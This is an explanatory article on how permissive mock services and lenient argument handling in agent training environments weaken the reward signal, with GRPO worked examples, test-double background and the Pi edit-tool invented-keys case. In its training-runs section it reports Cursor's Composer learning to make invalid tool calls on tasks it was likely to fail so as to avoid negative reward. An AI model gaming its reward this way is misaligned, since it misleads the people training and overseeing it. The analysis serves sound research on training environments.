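# Permissive mock APIs and missing error states in the environments that train tool-using AI agents

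## What a mock service is and how agents are trained on one

A mock service is a hand-written imitation of a real piece of software, such as a payment processor, a hotel booking system or a company's customer database. Programmers use mocks to test their own code without using the real service. A mock is one kind of test double, the general term in software testing for anything that stands in for a real component. An AI agent here is a language model that acts by calling software tools, for example to look up an order, change a booking or send an email. Agents learn much of this by trial and error over many thousands of attempts, often on a mock instead of the real service.

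Many mocks are permissive, meaning they accept calls or allow actions that the real service would refuse. A permissive mock might accept a refund request with no order number, never check who sent it, and report that the refund succeeded. An agent that practises on such a mock gets no chance to learn how the real service handles a bad request.

### From schema to reply

Take a customer-support agent for an online shop, with a tool for giving customers their money back: `refund_order(order_id, amount, currency)`. The developer starts by writing a tool schema, the published description of the tool's arguments, their types and which of them are required. In the format of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, the schema could look like this:

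```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount":   {"type": "integer", "description": "In the currency's smallest unit"},
      "currency": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code in lowercase"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"],
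    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

An amount of 4000 in US dollars therefore means $40.00. The `additionalProperties` line rules out any argument that the schema does not list.

The model receives this schema together with the customer's message. When it needs the tool it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments:

```json
{"name": "refund_order",
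 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1001", "amount": 4000, "currency": "usd"}}
```

The developer's program, not the model, reads the call, does the work (normally by contacting the payment service) and adds the reply to the conversation. The model reads the reply and either makes another call or answers the customer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps and gives refunds for lost orders as a typical use. Under the Model Context Protocol, the reply to a failed call also carries a flag, `isError`, so that the model can correct the arguments and try again.

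According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives only a tool's schema and results, never the code behind it. The model therefore can't distinguish a program that pays out $40 from one that does nothing but return "success" if their replies match. Apart from what it learned about payment services in pre-training, an agent can learn what a service forbids only from the schema or from having a request refused.

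### From task to reward

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at a training task. It begins with an instruction (such as "order A-1001 arrived broken, please refund it") and a fresh copy of the environment, which contains the mock service, its data and often a second language model that plays the customer. The agent makes a call, reads the reply, and repeats this until it gives a final answer or runs out of steps. A grader then assigns a reward, a number that measures how well the attempt went.

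Graders differ in what they check. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks either the final state of the environment or the whole record of the rollout. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model gives the verdict based on the differences between the mock's database before and after the attempt. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model scores the share of the task's subgoals that the agent reached and the share of the necessary questions it asked the user, and the reward drops to zero if the agent did something the task forbids. The mock can therefore affect training in two ways, through the replies that steer the rollout and through the records that the grader inspects. If the mock keeps no records, the grader has only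 the transcript.

A single reward means little, because some tasks are easy and others are hard. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper in 2024, deals with this by having the agent attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts. The advantage of a rollout is how much better it scored than the others in its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

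Suppose the agent attempts the refund task eight times. Five attempts earn a reward of 1 and three earn 0. The group mean is 0.625, and the standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) is 0.484. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and each failure has (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29. Training makes the text of the successful rollouts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages, with a limit on how far a single update can shift the probabilities.

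Every step of a rollout gets the same advantage, including steps that contributed nothing or were mistakes. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

### Why teams write mocks

The most obvious reason to train on a mock service is the number of calls. Lyu and colleagues trained on 15,096 tool-use tasks, going through the set twice with 16 rollouts per task each time. Their own estimates assume ten tool calls per rollout, which gives a total of about 4.8 million calls. The calls also arrive in bursts. Chen and colleagues run 2,048 rollouts in one batch, 64 for each of 32 tasks, and Wang and colleagues use 1,024 copies of their environments at every training step.

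Real services are not built for this. Stripe, a large payment company with detailed public documentation, makes a convenient yardstick. According to Stripe's *Rate limits*, an account may send 100 requests per second in live mode and 25 per second in the sandbox, an isolated test environment, and live mode allows 50 requests in progress at once by default. At the sandbox rate, 4.8 million calls would take more than two days even if the agents queued in perfect order. Stripe discourages developers from load testing in its sandbox at all, and recommends that they mock its interface instead, with delays copied from real calls. Another payment company, Checkout.com, gives much the same advice in *Can I use the sandbox environment for load testing?*

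Practice on the live service would also cost money. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, Stripe keeps its processing fee on the original payment when a merchant refunds it, so a shop that only paid and refunded itself would lose the fee each time. Wang and colleagues call training on real services prohibitively expensive and note that many services have no public programming interface to train on.

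Mock services are also safer to train on than live ones. GRPO needs failed attempts to compare with successful ones, and in a live payment account a failed attempt could be a refund to the wrong person. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but nobody can review the calls from 2,048 rollouts at a time.

The last reason is repeatability, which the advantage formula requires because comparing eight attempts at a task makes sense only if all eight faced the same task. With a real payment service, one attempt can change the next. Under the rules in Stripe's *Create a refund*, a merchant cannot refund a charge again after refunding it in full, so the second rollout in a group would get an error that the first did not, unless somebody created a new charge for each. According to Lyu and colleagues, when the same call in the same situation gets different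 replies, its estimated advantage varies from rollout to rollout and can change sign, so training encourages the call in one place and discourages it in another. In their own mock, a language model makes up the replies. To keep it consistent, they store each task's earlier calls and answers (about 30 entries on average) and reuse the stored answer when an equivalent call comes in. Wang and colleagues use ordinary program code with a database they can reset before each attempt.

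A mock doesn't have to be permissive to have these benefits, because it can reject bad calls cheaply, safely and in exactly the same way every time. But someone has to find out the real service's rules and code them, while a mock without those rules takes a minute to write.

### The refund stub beside a real payment service

Here is the refund tool as a stub, the simplest kind of mock, which returns a fixed answer whatever the call:

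```python
def refund_order(*args, **kwargs):
    return {
        "status": "success",
        "order": {"total": 4000, "card_number": "4242424242424242", "fraud_score": 12},
    }
```

Code like this is common. OpenAI's guide includes a sample `send_email` function that prints the message, sends nothing and returns the status "sent", with a comment telling developers to replace it with their own service. Stripe publishes a more careful mock, stripe-mock, which rejects unknown parameters and wrong types, but it stores nothing between requests and returns a success reply when a developer wants to test an error. Stripe offers it for basic sanity checks only and warns that mocks may differ from the real interface in "potentially dangerous" ways. Such mocks are fine for the intended user, a programmer who wants to check that a program sends the right request and who knows the reply is fake.

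The table below compares the stub with a real payment service for a $40 order paid in US dollars. Stripe's refund call is similar to `refund_order`, except that it takes a charge identifier instead of an order number. The right-hand column follows Stripe's rules, with status codes from Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, except for the currency rule, which comes from *Refund Errors*, documentation from another payment company, Rapyd.

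| Call or event | Stub | Real payment service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `refund_order("A-1001", 4000, "usd")` | "success" | A refund record with its own identifier and a status, such as succeeded or pending |
| The same call again | "success" | Error: the shop has already refunded this payment |
| `amount="forty dollars"` | "success" | Error: the amount must be a positive integer |
| `amount=400000` | "success" | Error: more than remains on the payment |
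| `currency="eur"` | "success" | Error: the refund must use the currency of the original payment |
| `order_id="A-9999"`, which does not exist | "success" | Error: invalid identifier |
| No valid key, or a key without permission for refunds | "success" | Error 401 or 403 |
| 200 calls in one second | 200 times "success" | Error 429 for calls over the limit |
| The connection breaks after the request goes out | Cannot happen | No reply, and the refund may or may not exist |

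### Five gaps

The differences in the table, together with the extra fields in the stub's reply, fall into five gaps.

1. Lenient arguments. The stub takes words where the schema asks for a number, and it takes an order that does not exist. A comparison with the schema would catch the words. Catching the missing order takes a mock that keeps a list of orders. A useful refusal also gives the reason: in Razorpay's *Create a Normal Refund*, a sample error for a refund that is too small states the minimum and names `amount` as the offending field.

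2. Constant success. Most of the stub's replies in the table are false successes, replies that report an effect which did not take place. Even for the one correct call, "success" is more than a real service would promise. A Stripe refund can sit at pending, and the customer's bank can send the money back as much as 30 days later, at which point the status changes to failed. Chen and colleagues argue that current training environments are idealised in this way quite generally, with tools that always behave stably.

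3. No authentication or rate limits. The stub never asks for a key and never tells the agent to slow down. Some builders leave login out deliberately: Wang and colleagues exclude it from their tasks and their databases, on the grounds that a person usually handles it. That is reasonable for the login screen. It does not cover the key that turns out, halfway through a job, to lack permission for refunds.

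4. No partial failure. A partial failure is an operation of which only a part took effect, or whose effect took place although the reply was lost. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome of a request that returns error 500 as indeterminate, since the refund may have gone through anyway. The safe way to retry after a lost reply is with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that repeating it does not repeat its effect. Without some such protection the shop can pay twice. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* gives the example of a $25 refund that a merchant accidentally sends two times, for a total of $50, and lists retries after network errors among the causes of repeat requests.

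5. Exposed internal state. The stub hands over a full card number and a fraud score with every refund. Real services hold such things back. Stripe's *Errors* notes, for instance, that replies about the cards a business issues through Stripe leave out the number and security code unless the developer asks for them. An agent that got used to checking the fraud score before each refund would find no such field in production.

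The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. A mock that met those four requirements would do much to close the first, third and fifth gaps, and a mock that always returns success already conflicts with the protocol's rules for reporting errors. Partial failure is harder to specify in a protocol because it happens by accident, so the author of the mock has to simulate it deliberately.

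## What software testing has learned from over-mocking

Programmers knew about the problem with permissive mocks long before anyone trained an agent on one. *On Mocks and Mockist Testing* (Golick, 2010) describes a complaint that was already common on programming blogs. A developer replaces a component with a mock, the component's interface changes, and the tests keep passing because they only ran against the mock. The bloggers called this over-mocking. Most of what testers have learned about it also applies, within limits, to mock services for agents.

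### Five kinds of test double

The usual vocabulary comes from Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, a textbook chapter that borrows the word "double" from the stunt doubles of film. Suppose a program books hotel rooms and emails each guest a confirmation. A test of that program could use any of five doubles:

- A dummy fills a gap in an argument list. If the booking function demands a logger and the test has nothing to do with logging, an empty object will do.
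- A stub returns fixed answers, such as "room 204 is free". Meszaros calls a stub that returns valid values a responder, and one that returns errors or raises exceptions a saboteur.
- A spy is a stub that also records the calls it receives. A spy in place of the email service lets the test count the messages afterwards.
- A mock, in the strict sense, holds a list of the calls it should receive and fails the test if a call is missing or has the wrong arguments.
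- A fake really works but takes shortcuts. A fake hotel system could keep its bookings in memory, so that a room booked in one call is no longer free in the next.

Outside textbooks, people call all five "mocks", and Meszaros notes that the term often covers stubs and sometimes fakes. By the textbook definitions, the mock services that agents train on are mostly stubs or fakes. The refund stub is a responder, and the resettable databases of Wang and colleagues are fakes.

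### Checking state and checking interactions

A test can judge a program by the state it leaves behind or by the calls it makes. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, explains the difference with a warehouse that holds 50 bottles of a whisky and an order for all 50. A state check fills the order and then looks at the result: the order should be full and the warehouse empty. An interaction check puts a mock in place of the warehouse and confirms that the order first asked whether 50 bottles were in stock and then told the warehouse to remove 50. (Fowler's own terms are state verification and behavior verification.)

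State checks let programmers rewrite the code as long as the result stays the same, while interaction checks tend to break when the calls change. But some mistakes only show up in the calls. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (Zhu, Terragni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that downloads a file, retries if the download fails, and saves the file to a database. A stub makes the first download fail and the second succeed. The program then reports success, but only the calls show whether it tried exactly twice, used the right address and saved the file.

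Developers check few of the calls made to test doubles. Zhu and colleagues ran 4,652 tests that interacted with doubles, drawn from 11 popular Java projects. Developers had checked at least one call to a double in 41% of the tests, but those checks covered only 9% of all the calls.

Graders for agents also check either state, by comparing databases, or interactions, by reading the record of a rollout.

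### What doubles do well

Doubles are fast. Meszaros and colleagues once replaced a database with tables in memory, and their tests ran 50 times faster.

They also isolate the code under test. If every test uses doubles for the surrounding components, a bug usually breaks only the tests of the component that contains it. With real components, the same bug can cause failures throughout the test suite. Fowler, who prefers real objects, reports that programmers who share his preference don't see this as much of a problem, because the source of the failures is usually easy to spot.

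The benefit that matters most for agents is that doubles produce rare errors on demand, as Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry (2022), in *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks*, point out. No hotel company will make its booking service time out because a developer would like to see what happens. In Python's standard mocking library it takes one line:

```python
client.book.side_effect = TimeoutError
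```

So a double can give a program more practice with failure than the real service would. It just needs somebody to write that line.

### How a test passes on broken code

Here is a small booking function with its test:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def book_room(client, room, nights):
    reply = client.book(room=room, nights=nights)
    return reply["status"] == "confirmed"

def test_book_room():
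    client = Mock()
    client.book.return_value = {"status": "confirmed"}
    assert book_room(client, "204", 3)
    client.book.assert_called_once_with(room="204", nights=3)
```

The test passes, but it shows only that the function and the test double agree. The author wrote both believing that the hotel service takes a number of nights and returns "confirmed".

If the hotel company replaces `nights` with a check-out date and rejects calls in the old format, every real booking will fail, but the test will still pass. If a colleague then corrects `book_room`, the test will fail because its last line checks for the old argument.

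Fowler warns that incorrect mock expectations can produce tests that "run green but mask inherent errors". He recommends adding broader tests that run the whole system, and Meszaros recommends at least one test without the test double. The equivalent for agent tools is to check the mock's behaviour against the real service.

Another remedy is to copy the double's behaviour from the real component rather than have the test's author invent it. Tiwari and colleagues built a tool, RICK, that records calls inside a running program and turns them into tests with mocks. In three Java applications, 154 of the 294 generated tests (52%) fully reproduced what had happened in production, so recording alone evidently doesn't make a double faithful. RICK also mocks only a project's own components, not outside libraries, so it doesn't provide a mock of a payment or booking service.

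### Mocks that accept any call

Python's `Mock` is about as permissive as a test double can be. Code can call any method on it with any arguments, even if the real object has no such method. Unless the developer sets a return value, the call returns another mock, which Python treats as true in an `if` statement. Code that checks whether a booking succeeded can therefore proceed as if it had, even though the developer never specified a result.

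The Python documentation for *unittest.mock* says that tests with mocks "can all pass even though your code is broken", and calls this a flaw of mocking in general. The Python Basics tutorial uses the term *mock drift* for the gap that opens as the real interface changes and the mock does not.

Autospeccing is the library's partial answer. The developer passes in the real class, for example with `create_autospec(BookingClient, instance=True)`, and Python builds a mock with the same methods and the same argument lists. If the real method now takes `room` and `check_out`, the two kinds of mock treat mistakes as follows:

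| Mistake | Plain `Mock` | Autospecced mock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelt method, `client.bok(...)` | No error | `AttributeError` |
| Old argument, `nights=3` | No error | `TypeError` |
| Wrong type, `check_out=3` | No error | No error |
| A room that does not exist | No error | No error |
| A test reply that the real service never sends | No error | No error |

Autospeccing would have caught the hotel bug if the developer had installed the new version of the hotel company's client library. It compares calls with the class on the developer's machine and never contacts the service, so if the service changes before the developer updates the library, the test still passes.

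The Python documentation lists further gaps in autospeccing. It can't see attributes that are created only when an object is instantiated, which is common, so it wrongly rejects code that uses them. Where a class sets an attribute to `None` as a placeholder, autospeccing has nothing to copy and substitutes an ordinary mock that accepts anything. Partly because of such problems, autospeccing is off by default.

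In an agent environment, checking each call's argument names against the tool schema catches about as much as autospeccing does. The rules in the lower half of the table need separate code.

### How much developers mock

*Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking* (Ahmed, Opu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the older surveys. Mostafa and Wang analysed 5,000 open-source GitHub projects. Ahmed and colleagues report that they found mocking frameworks in 23% of the test code, but the figure more likely means 23% of the projects that had tests. Spadini and colleagues studied more than 2,000 components that tests depend on, in open-source and industrial projects, and surveyed over 100 developers. The developers mostly mocked infrastructure such as databases and web services, and rarely mocked classes containing the program's own business rules. Their main difficulty was keeping the mocks consistent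 with the components they replaced.

Developers tend to mock the components they don't control, which are also the ones whose behaviour they are most likely to get wrong. Outside services also seem to be hard to imitate. Ahmed and colleagues sorted 25,302 Stack Overflow questions about mocking into 30 topics. Questions on web requests and responses were among those more likely to go unanswered and slower to get an accepted answer.

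Test doubles can also remain in a suite after they stop being useful. An unnecessary stubbing is a fixed reply that a test sets up but the program never requests. Li and Fazzini (2024), in *Automatically Removing Unnecessary Stubbings from Test Suites*, searched 128 Java projects and found unnecessary stubbings in 40 of them (31%). There, 280 definitions produced 1,529 unnecessary stubbings as the tests ran, although a single project accounted for about a third of these, mostly because of a loop. An unused reply does no immediate harm, but it shows that a test can pass even when it specifies a response to a service call that the program never makes.

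Coding agents now write many tests. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories with configuration files for coding agents. They used author and co-author labels to identify 48,563 agent commits among about 1.25 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

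That gap shrinks when agents and humans work on the same project. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for the rest, a difference Hora and Robbes class as small. In 282 repositories with fewer agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference they class as negligible. Much of the overall difference may therefore come from which projects people use agents on. Some of the "human" commits could also contain unlabeled agent-written code.

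Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for names that contain words like "mock", "stub" or "fake". This measures how often agents add test doubles, but not whether the doubles were wrong or the tests were any worse, so the question in their title remains unanswered.

### Errors that nobody tested

Over-mocking usually means using too many test doubles. There is better evidence for the opposite complaint, that tests use too few doubles that deliberately produce errors. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 serious user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

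In 92% of the catastrophic failures, something minor had gone wrong first, the software had noticed and signalled an error, and the code for handling that error then made things worse. Among the other 150 failures, only 25% involved bad error handling. The catastrophic cases break down like this:

| Cause | Share of catastrophic failures |
| --- | --- |
| Handler ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
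| Handler shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| Handler contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" note | 2% |
| Handler was wrong in a way that running it once would expose | 23% |
| Complex mistake in the handler | 34% |
| Not a mistake in error handling | 8% |

The first four rows add up to the 58% that Yuan and colleagues say simple testing could have caught. One case came from HBase, a database that splits a table's regions when they grow too large. HBase removed the old region from its index and then began the split. An unreliable file system raised an error, the handler wrote "split failed" to the log and did nothing else, and the data was lost. The eventual fix was to retry.

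Yuan and colleagues did not study mocks, but their findings are relevant to test doubles because a test whose doubles always succeed never runs the error handler. They can't say how often error handlers work, since an error that a program handles well never becomes a failure report, and their sample covers only one kind of software.

Earlier tests that injected random errors into these systems had missed the remaining bugs. In many cases, the error would do damage only after a rare sequence of events. Yuan and colleagues suggest working backwards from each error handler to construct a test that reaches it.

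Service-level fault injection is another systematic approach, designed for programs made of many small services that call each other over a network. Filibuster, a research tool that Christopher Meiklejohn and colleagues presented in 2021, starts from a test that already passes. It finds the remote calls made during the test and reruns the test with those calls failing, for instance with a timeout or an error code, both one at a time and in combination. The developer no longer has to think of each failure and write a saboteur for it. The method can only break calls made during some test, so it doesn't cover rare states that no test reaches.

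### Where the analogy with agents stops

A test leaves the program as it was. If the double is wrong, the harm goes through a person who reads "passed" and ships broken code. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the way it chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. A mistake in the mock can end up in the model's weights and go with the agent to the real service, where the mock is long gone. (A team that uses a mock only to evaluate a finished agent is in the tester's position, and there the analogy holds well.)

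An agent in training also explores, whereas the function `book_room` makes the same kind of call every time, so a gap elsewhere in the test double doesn't affect it. The agent tries many kinds of calls over thousands of rollouts, and GRPO reinforces whatever appears in the rollouts that score well. The agent therefore has a fair chance of finding a gap that no programmer would stumble on, and of being rewarded for using it.

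A training mock needs to be closer to a complete fake than to a stub, because it has to return sensible responses to calls its author never planned for. Meszaros gives testers the standard advice to build only the functions that a particular test needs. That makes sense when the author knows what the code will call, but nobody knows in advance what an agent will call.

The lesson from Yuan and colleagues also needs adjusting for language models. Ordinary code sends a given error to the same handler each time, so a single run can expose a badly broken handler. A language model has no separate handler for timeouts. Its reaction can depend on the wording of the error, the earlier conversation and chance, so an agent that recovers from one timeout may still mishandle the next.

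The biggest difference is that a bad mock is harder to repair once a model has trained on it. A tester can correct a bad test double and rerun the test, but a training team has to correct the mock and then train out the habit the model learned from it.

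## How lenient argument handling teaches invalid calls

When a mock accepts a call that breaks the tool schema, the agent gets the same reply it would get for a correct call. Some of this leniency is in the tool, but often more is in the harness, the program that runs the agent, turns the model's text into tool calls and passes back the replies.

### Five forms of leniency

The table shows what five common kinds of leniency do to a call to the refund tool, `refund_order`.

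| Form | What the agent sends | What the mock does | What the agent doesn't find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored unknown field | A valid call plus `dry_run=true` | Drops the field and pays the refund | The tool has no trial mode |
| Parameter alias | `order="A-1001"` | Reads it as `order_id` | The argument's real name |
| Type coercion | `amount="40.00"` | Converts the text to the integer 40 | The amount is in cents, so this refund is 40 cents |
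| Silent default | No currency | Fills in `usd` | The currency is required, and this order may be in euros |
| Repaired JSON | Single quotes, or a missing bracket | Fixes the text, then reads it | How to write valid JSON |

Accepting aliases and repairing JSON usually preserve what the agent meant. Coercing values and filling in defaults involve a guess, and if the guess is wrong, the call can transfer the wrong amount of money and still return "success" to the agent.

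Coding agents do a lot of this lenient argument handling. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, looked through the compressed code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its edit tool accepts `old_str` for `old_string` and `path` for `file_path`, and the program also converts types, repairs broken Unicode sequences and silently drops keys it doesn't recognise. Another coding agent, oh-my-pi, wraps a single piece of text in a list if the schema requires a list. These repairs are sensible in a finished product because the user wants the file edited, and a repair saves a round trip to the model.

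Some training code is lenient too. *Tool-R0* (2026) presents a method for training models to call tools and describes its parser as "super-relaxed". The parser accepts Python-style dictionaries as well as JSON, ignores the code fences that models often put around JSON, and looks for the arguments elsewhere if they aren't in the `arguments` field. Placeholders such as "..." still earn no reward. Leniency has a purpose early in training, when fully correct calls are rare and a strict grader would give nearly every attempt a zero.

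Lenient argument handling can mislead the environment's builders as well as the agent. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that the parser's rules determine which calls count as valid, while a separate recovery policy determines whether the harness reports, repairs or retries the rest. If a team counts invalid calls only after the repairs, it can record none for a model that makes many.

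### The arithmetic for eight rollouts

Suppose the agent attempts the refund task eight times under GRPO, a training method that compares attempts at the same task. All eight attempts are sound, except that three add an invented field, `notify=true`, to the refund call. What the model learns about that field depends on how the mock API handles it.

| What happens to the three calls | Reward, valid calls | Reward, invented field | Advantage, valid calls | Advantage, invented field |
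| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mock ignores the field | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mock refuses, and the task fails | 1 | 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Mock refuses, and a free retry succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mock refuses, and the retry costs 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

The equal rewards in the first row give the model no learning signal. Their standard deviation is zero, and trainers add a small constant to avoid dividing by it, as *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The model also gets no signal when every rollout fails, a problem that *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) sets out to fix. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that many prompts in tool-call training give no learning signal.

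A careful builder might miss the case in the third row. The mock is strict and returns a good error message, and the agent corrects the call. But if the grader checks only the outcome, the three clumsy attempts score the same as the five clean ones.

A small penalty for the extra turn restores the full signal. With rewards of 1 and 0.95, the mean is 0.98125 and the standard deviation is 0.0242, so the advantages are the same as if the three rollouts had failed outright. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the constant in the denominator. Even a reward of −1 for the three rollouts would still give advantages of +0.77 and −1.29.

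That holds only if the eight rollouts differ in no other way. Suppose instead that the mock ignores the invented field and that three of the five rollouts with valid calls fail for an unrelated reason, such as refunding the wrong order. The three rollouts with the invented field now get +0.77 each, while the five with valid calls average −0.46, so training makes the field more likely.

The small penalty also has much less effect in a group that includes both failures and successes. If four rollouts fail, two succeed cleanly and two succeed after a retry with a 0.05 penalty, the clean successes get an advantage of +1.05 and the retried ones +0.95. Training therefore reinforces the malformed call almost as strongly as the correct one.

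If the mock ignores an invented field and the field is uncorrelated with success, the field's average advantage over many groups is zero. Leniency alone therefore removes the pressure against invented fields without steadily pushing the agent towards them, and whether the agent uses them depends on chance or on habits the model picked up elsewhere. Training steadily reinforces an invented field only if it correlates with success, for instance because rollouts that solve hard tasks also tend to contain more elaborate calls.

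### What training runs show

*rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a training setup close to the free retry in the table, in which models solved mathematics problems with a Python tool. A failed call returned an error message, the model could try again, and the reward depended only on the final answer. In rollouts that reached the right answer, the share of tool calls with errors fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B.

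*rStar2-Agent* addresses the problem without changing the reward. It generates twice as many rollouts per problem as training needs and, when selecting successful ones to learn from, favours those with few tool errors. With this selection, the error rate kept falling. The percentages include crashes and timeouts in the model's Python code as well as broken schemas, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of error.

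Long tasks weaken the signal further. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its own model, Composer. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, reads "Tool not found" and carries on. One such error among hundreds of calls barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools. For that turn only, it trains the model towards what the model would have written with the hint in view.

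A simpler option is to give extra reward when every call in a rollout runs without an error. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *MENTOR*, where they trained small models on mathematics with a Python tool. Invalid calls fell almost to zero during training with the extra reward, but stayed frequent and erratic without it.

The clearest case of a model learning to make invalid calls comes from Cursor, where the cause was a mistake in the training data rather than a lenient tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor trained Composer on its interactions with real users and at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call. A failed task earned a negative reward but an invalid call earned none, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls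 as negative examples.

So discarding bad calls can be worse than ignoring their errors. An invented field has no effect on the score under a lenient mock, but under Cursor's original rule a model could avoid a bad score by making a broken call.

Strict checking of tool calls can also have side effects. In their *Agent World Model* environments, Wang and colleagues ended a rollout with a reward of −1 as soon as the agent made a malformed call. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 65.9 overall on BFCLv3, a benchmark for tool calling, but its score on the benchmark's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8. They suspect the format check caused the drop, because it always encouraged tool use and penalised refusals. The evidence for this side effect is weak, since the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed on those tests and the 14-billion one improved slightly. It is still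 a good reason to ensure that a strict format check accepts "I can't do this with the tools I have" as a valid answer.

### Invented fields in the Pi edit tool

The best-known example of this kind of failure in a leading commercial model came to light in July 2026. It concerns Pi, a minimal coding agent whose author, Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, wrote it after years of using other people's. Pi's edit tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with the old text and the new text. Ronacher noticed that two new Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes added a key that the schema doesn't contain:

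```json
{
  "path": "src/app.py",
  "edits": [
    {"oldText": "retries = 3",
     "newText": "retries = 5",
     "requireUnique": true}
  ]
}
```

Pi rejected such calls and asked the model to try again. The extra key varied from one attempt to the next. Besides `requireUnique`, Ronacher saw `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost`, `oldText2` and about a dozen others. In the rejected calls that he inspected, the old and new text were correct byte for byte, so the edits would have worked without the extra keys.

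A fresh request to edit a file never produced the failure, and Ronacher could reproduce it only with session records from another Pi user. When he continued that user's session with Opus 4.8, around 20% of the calls failed. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the conversation halved the rate. Anthropic's strict mode, which keeps the model from writing anything that breaks the schema, eliminated the failures in his runs.

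Neither the older Claude models nor OpenAI's Codex models showed the problem, though he had no access to the latest Codex model, 5.6. He also left out Claude Fable, a more capable Anthropic model, because he wasn't sure whether Anthropic's classifiers would silently switch him to Opus.

This is a solid bug report but a weak measurement, since the 20% comes from a single session and Ronacher gives no number of trials. The bug disappears under strict mode, but that is little evidence of its cause, because strict mode blocks invented keys regardless of why the model produced them.

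### Was a forgiving harness the cause?

Ronacher's strongest hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something very like it, though he acknowledges that outsiders can't know what Anthropic's training environments look like. Claude Code drops unknown keys, so a call with an extra field would still complete the task and earn its reward, and training would do little to remove the habit.

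According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulated harness whose tools matched those of its own command-line product. No comparable details about Opus 4.8's training are public.

The arithmetic supports half of the hypothesis, that training won't remove extra fields if the harness ignores them. But leniency alone doesn't explain why newer Claude models started adding extra fields to Pi's edits when older ones didn't.

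Ronacher's second idea might fill this gap. Claude Code's edit tool takes one old text, one new text and an optional setting called `replace_all`. A model trained heavily on that tool may have learned that an edit can end with one more field. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model makes up a plausible name, different each time. This would explain the variety of the keys rather well.

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed that overfitting to one schema can produce invalid calls even without lenient argument handling. They trained small models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with tools that refused malformed calls. Then they changed the schema by merging 13 tools into five, so that `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the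 new tools.

A model trained with only one-line tool descriptions got the format wrong in 81.2% of its attempts, with calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`. Adding a list of available tools after every step during training reduced that only to 75.1%. With both the list and fuller descriptions that explained each tool's preconditions and purpose, 95.7% of the calls had a valid format. In another run with the one-line descriptions, the trained model completed 2.7% of tasks under the new schema, down from 13.5% before training.

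That last result looks a lot like better models making worse tool calls, even though it involved no lenient tool. The comparison is limited because Kim and colleagues used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The calls they quote also have the wrong tool name, whereas Opus 4.8 wrote a correct edit and then added to it.

Willison (2026), in a blog post that links to *Better Models*, also attributes the case to training on Claude Code's own edit tools, but he reports no tests of his own. He mentions that OpenAI trains its models to use a different editing tool, `apply_patch`. The Codex models that Ronacher tested had no trouble with Pi, so training a model on its developer's own tool evidently doesn't always make it worse at using other tools.

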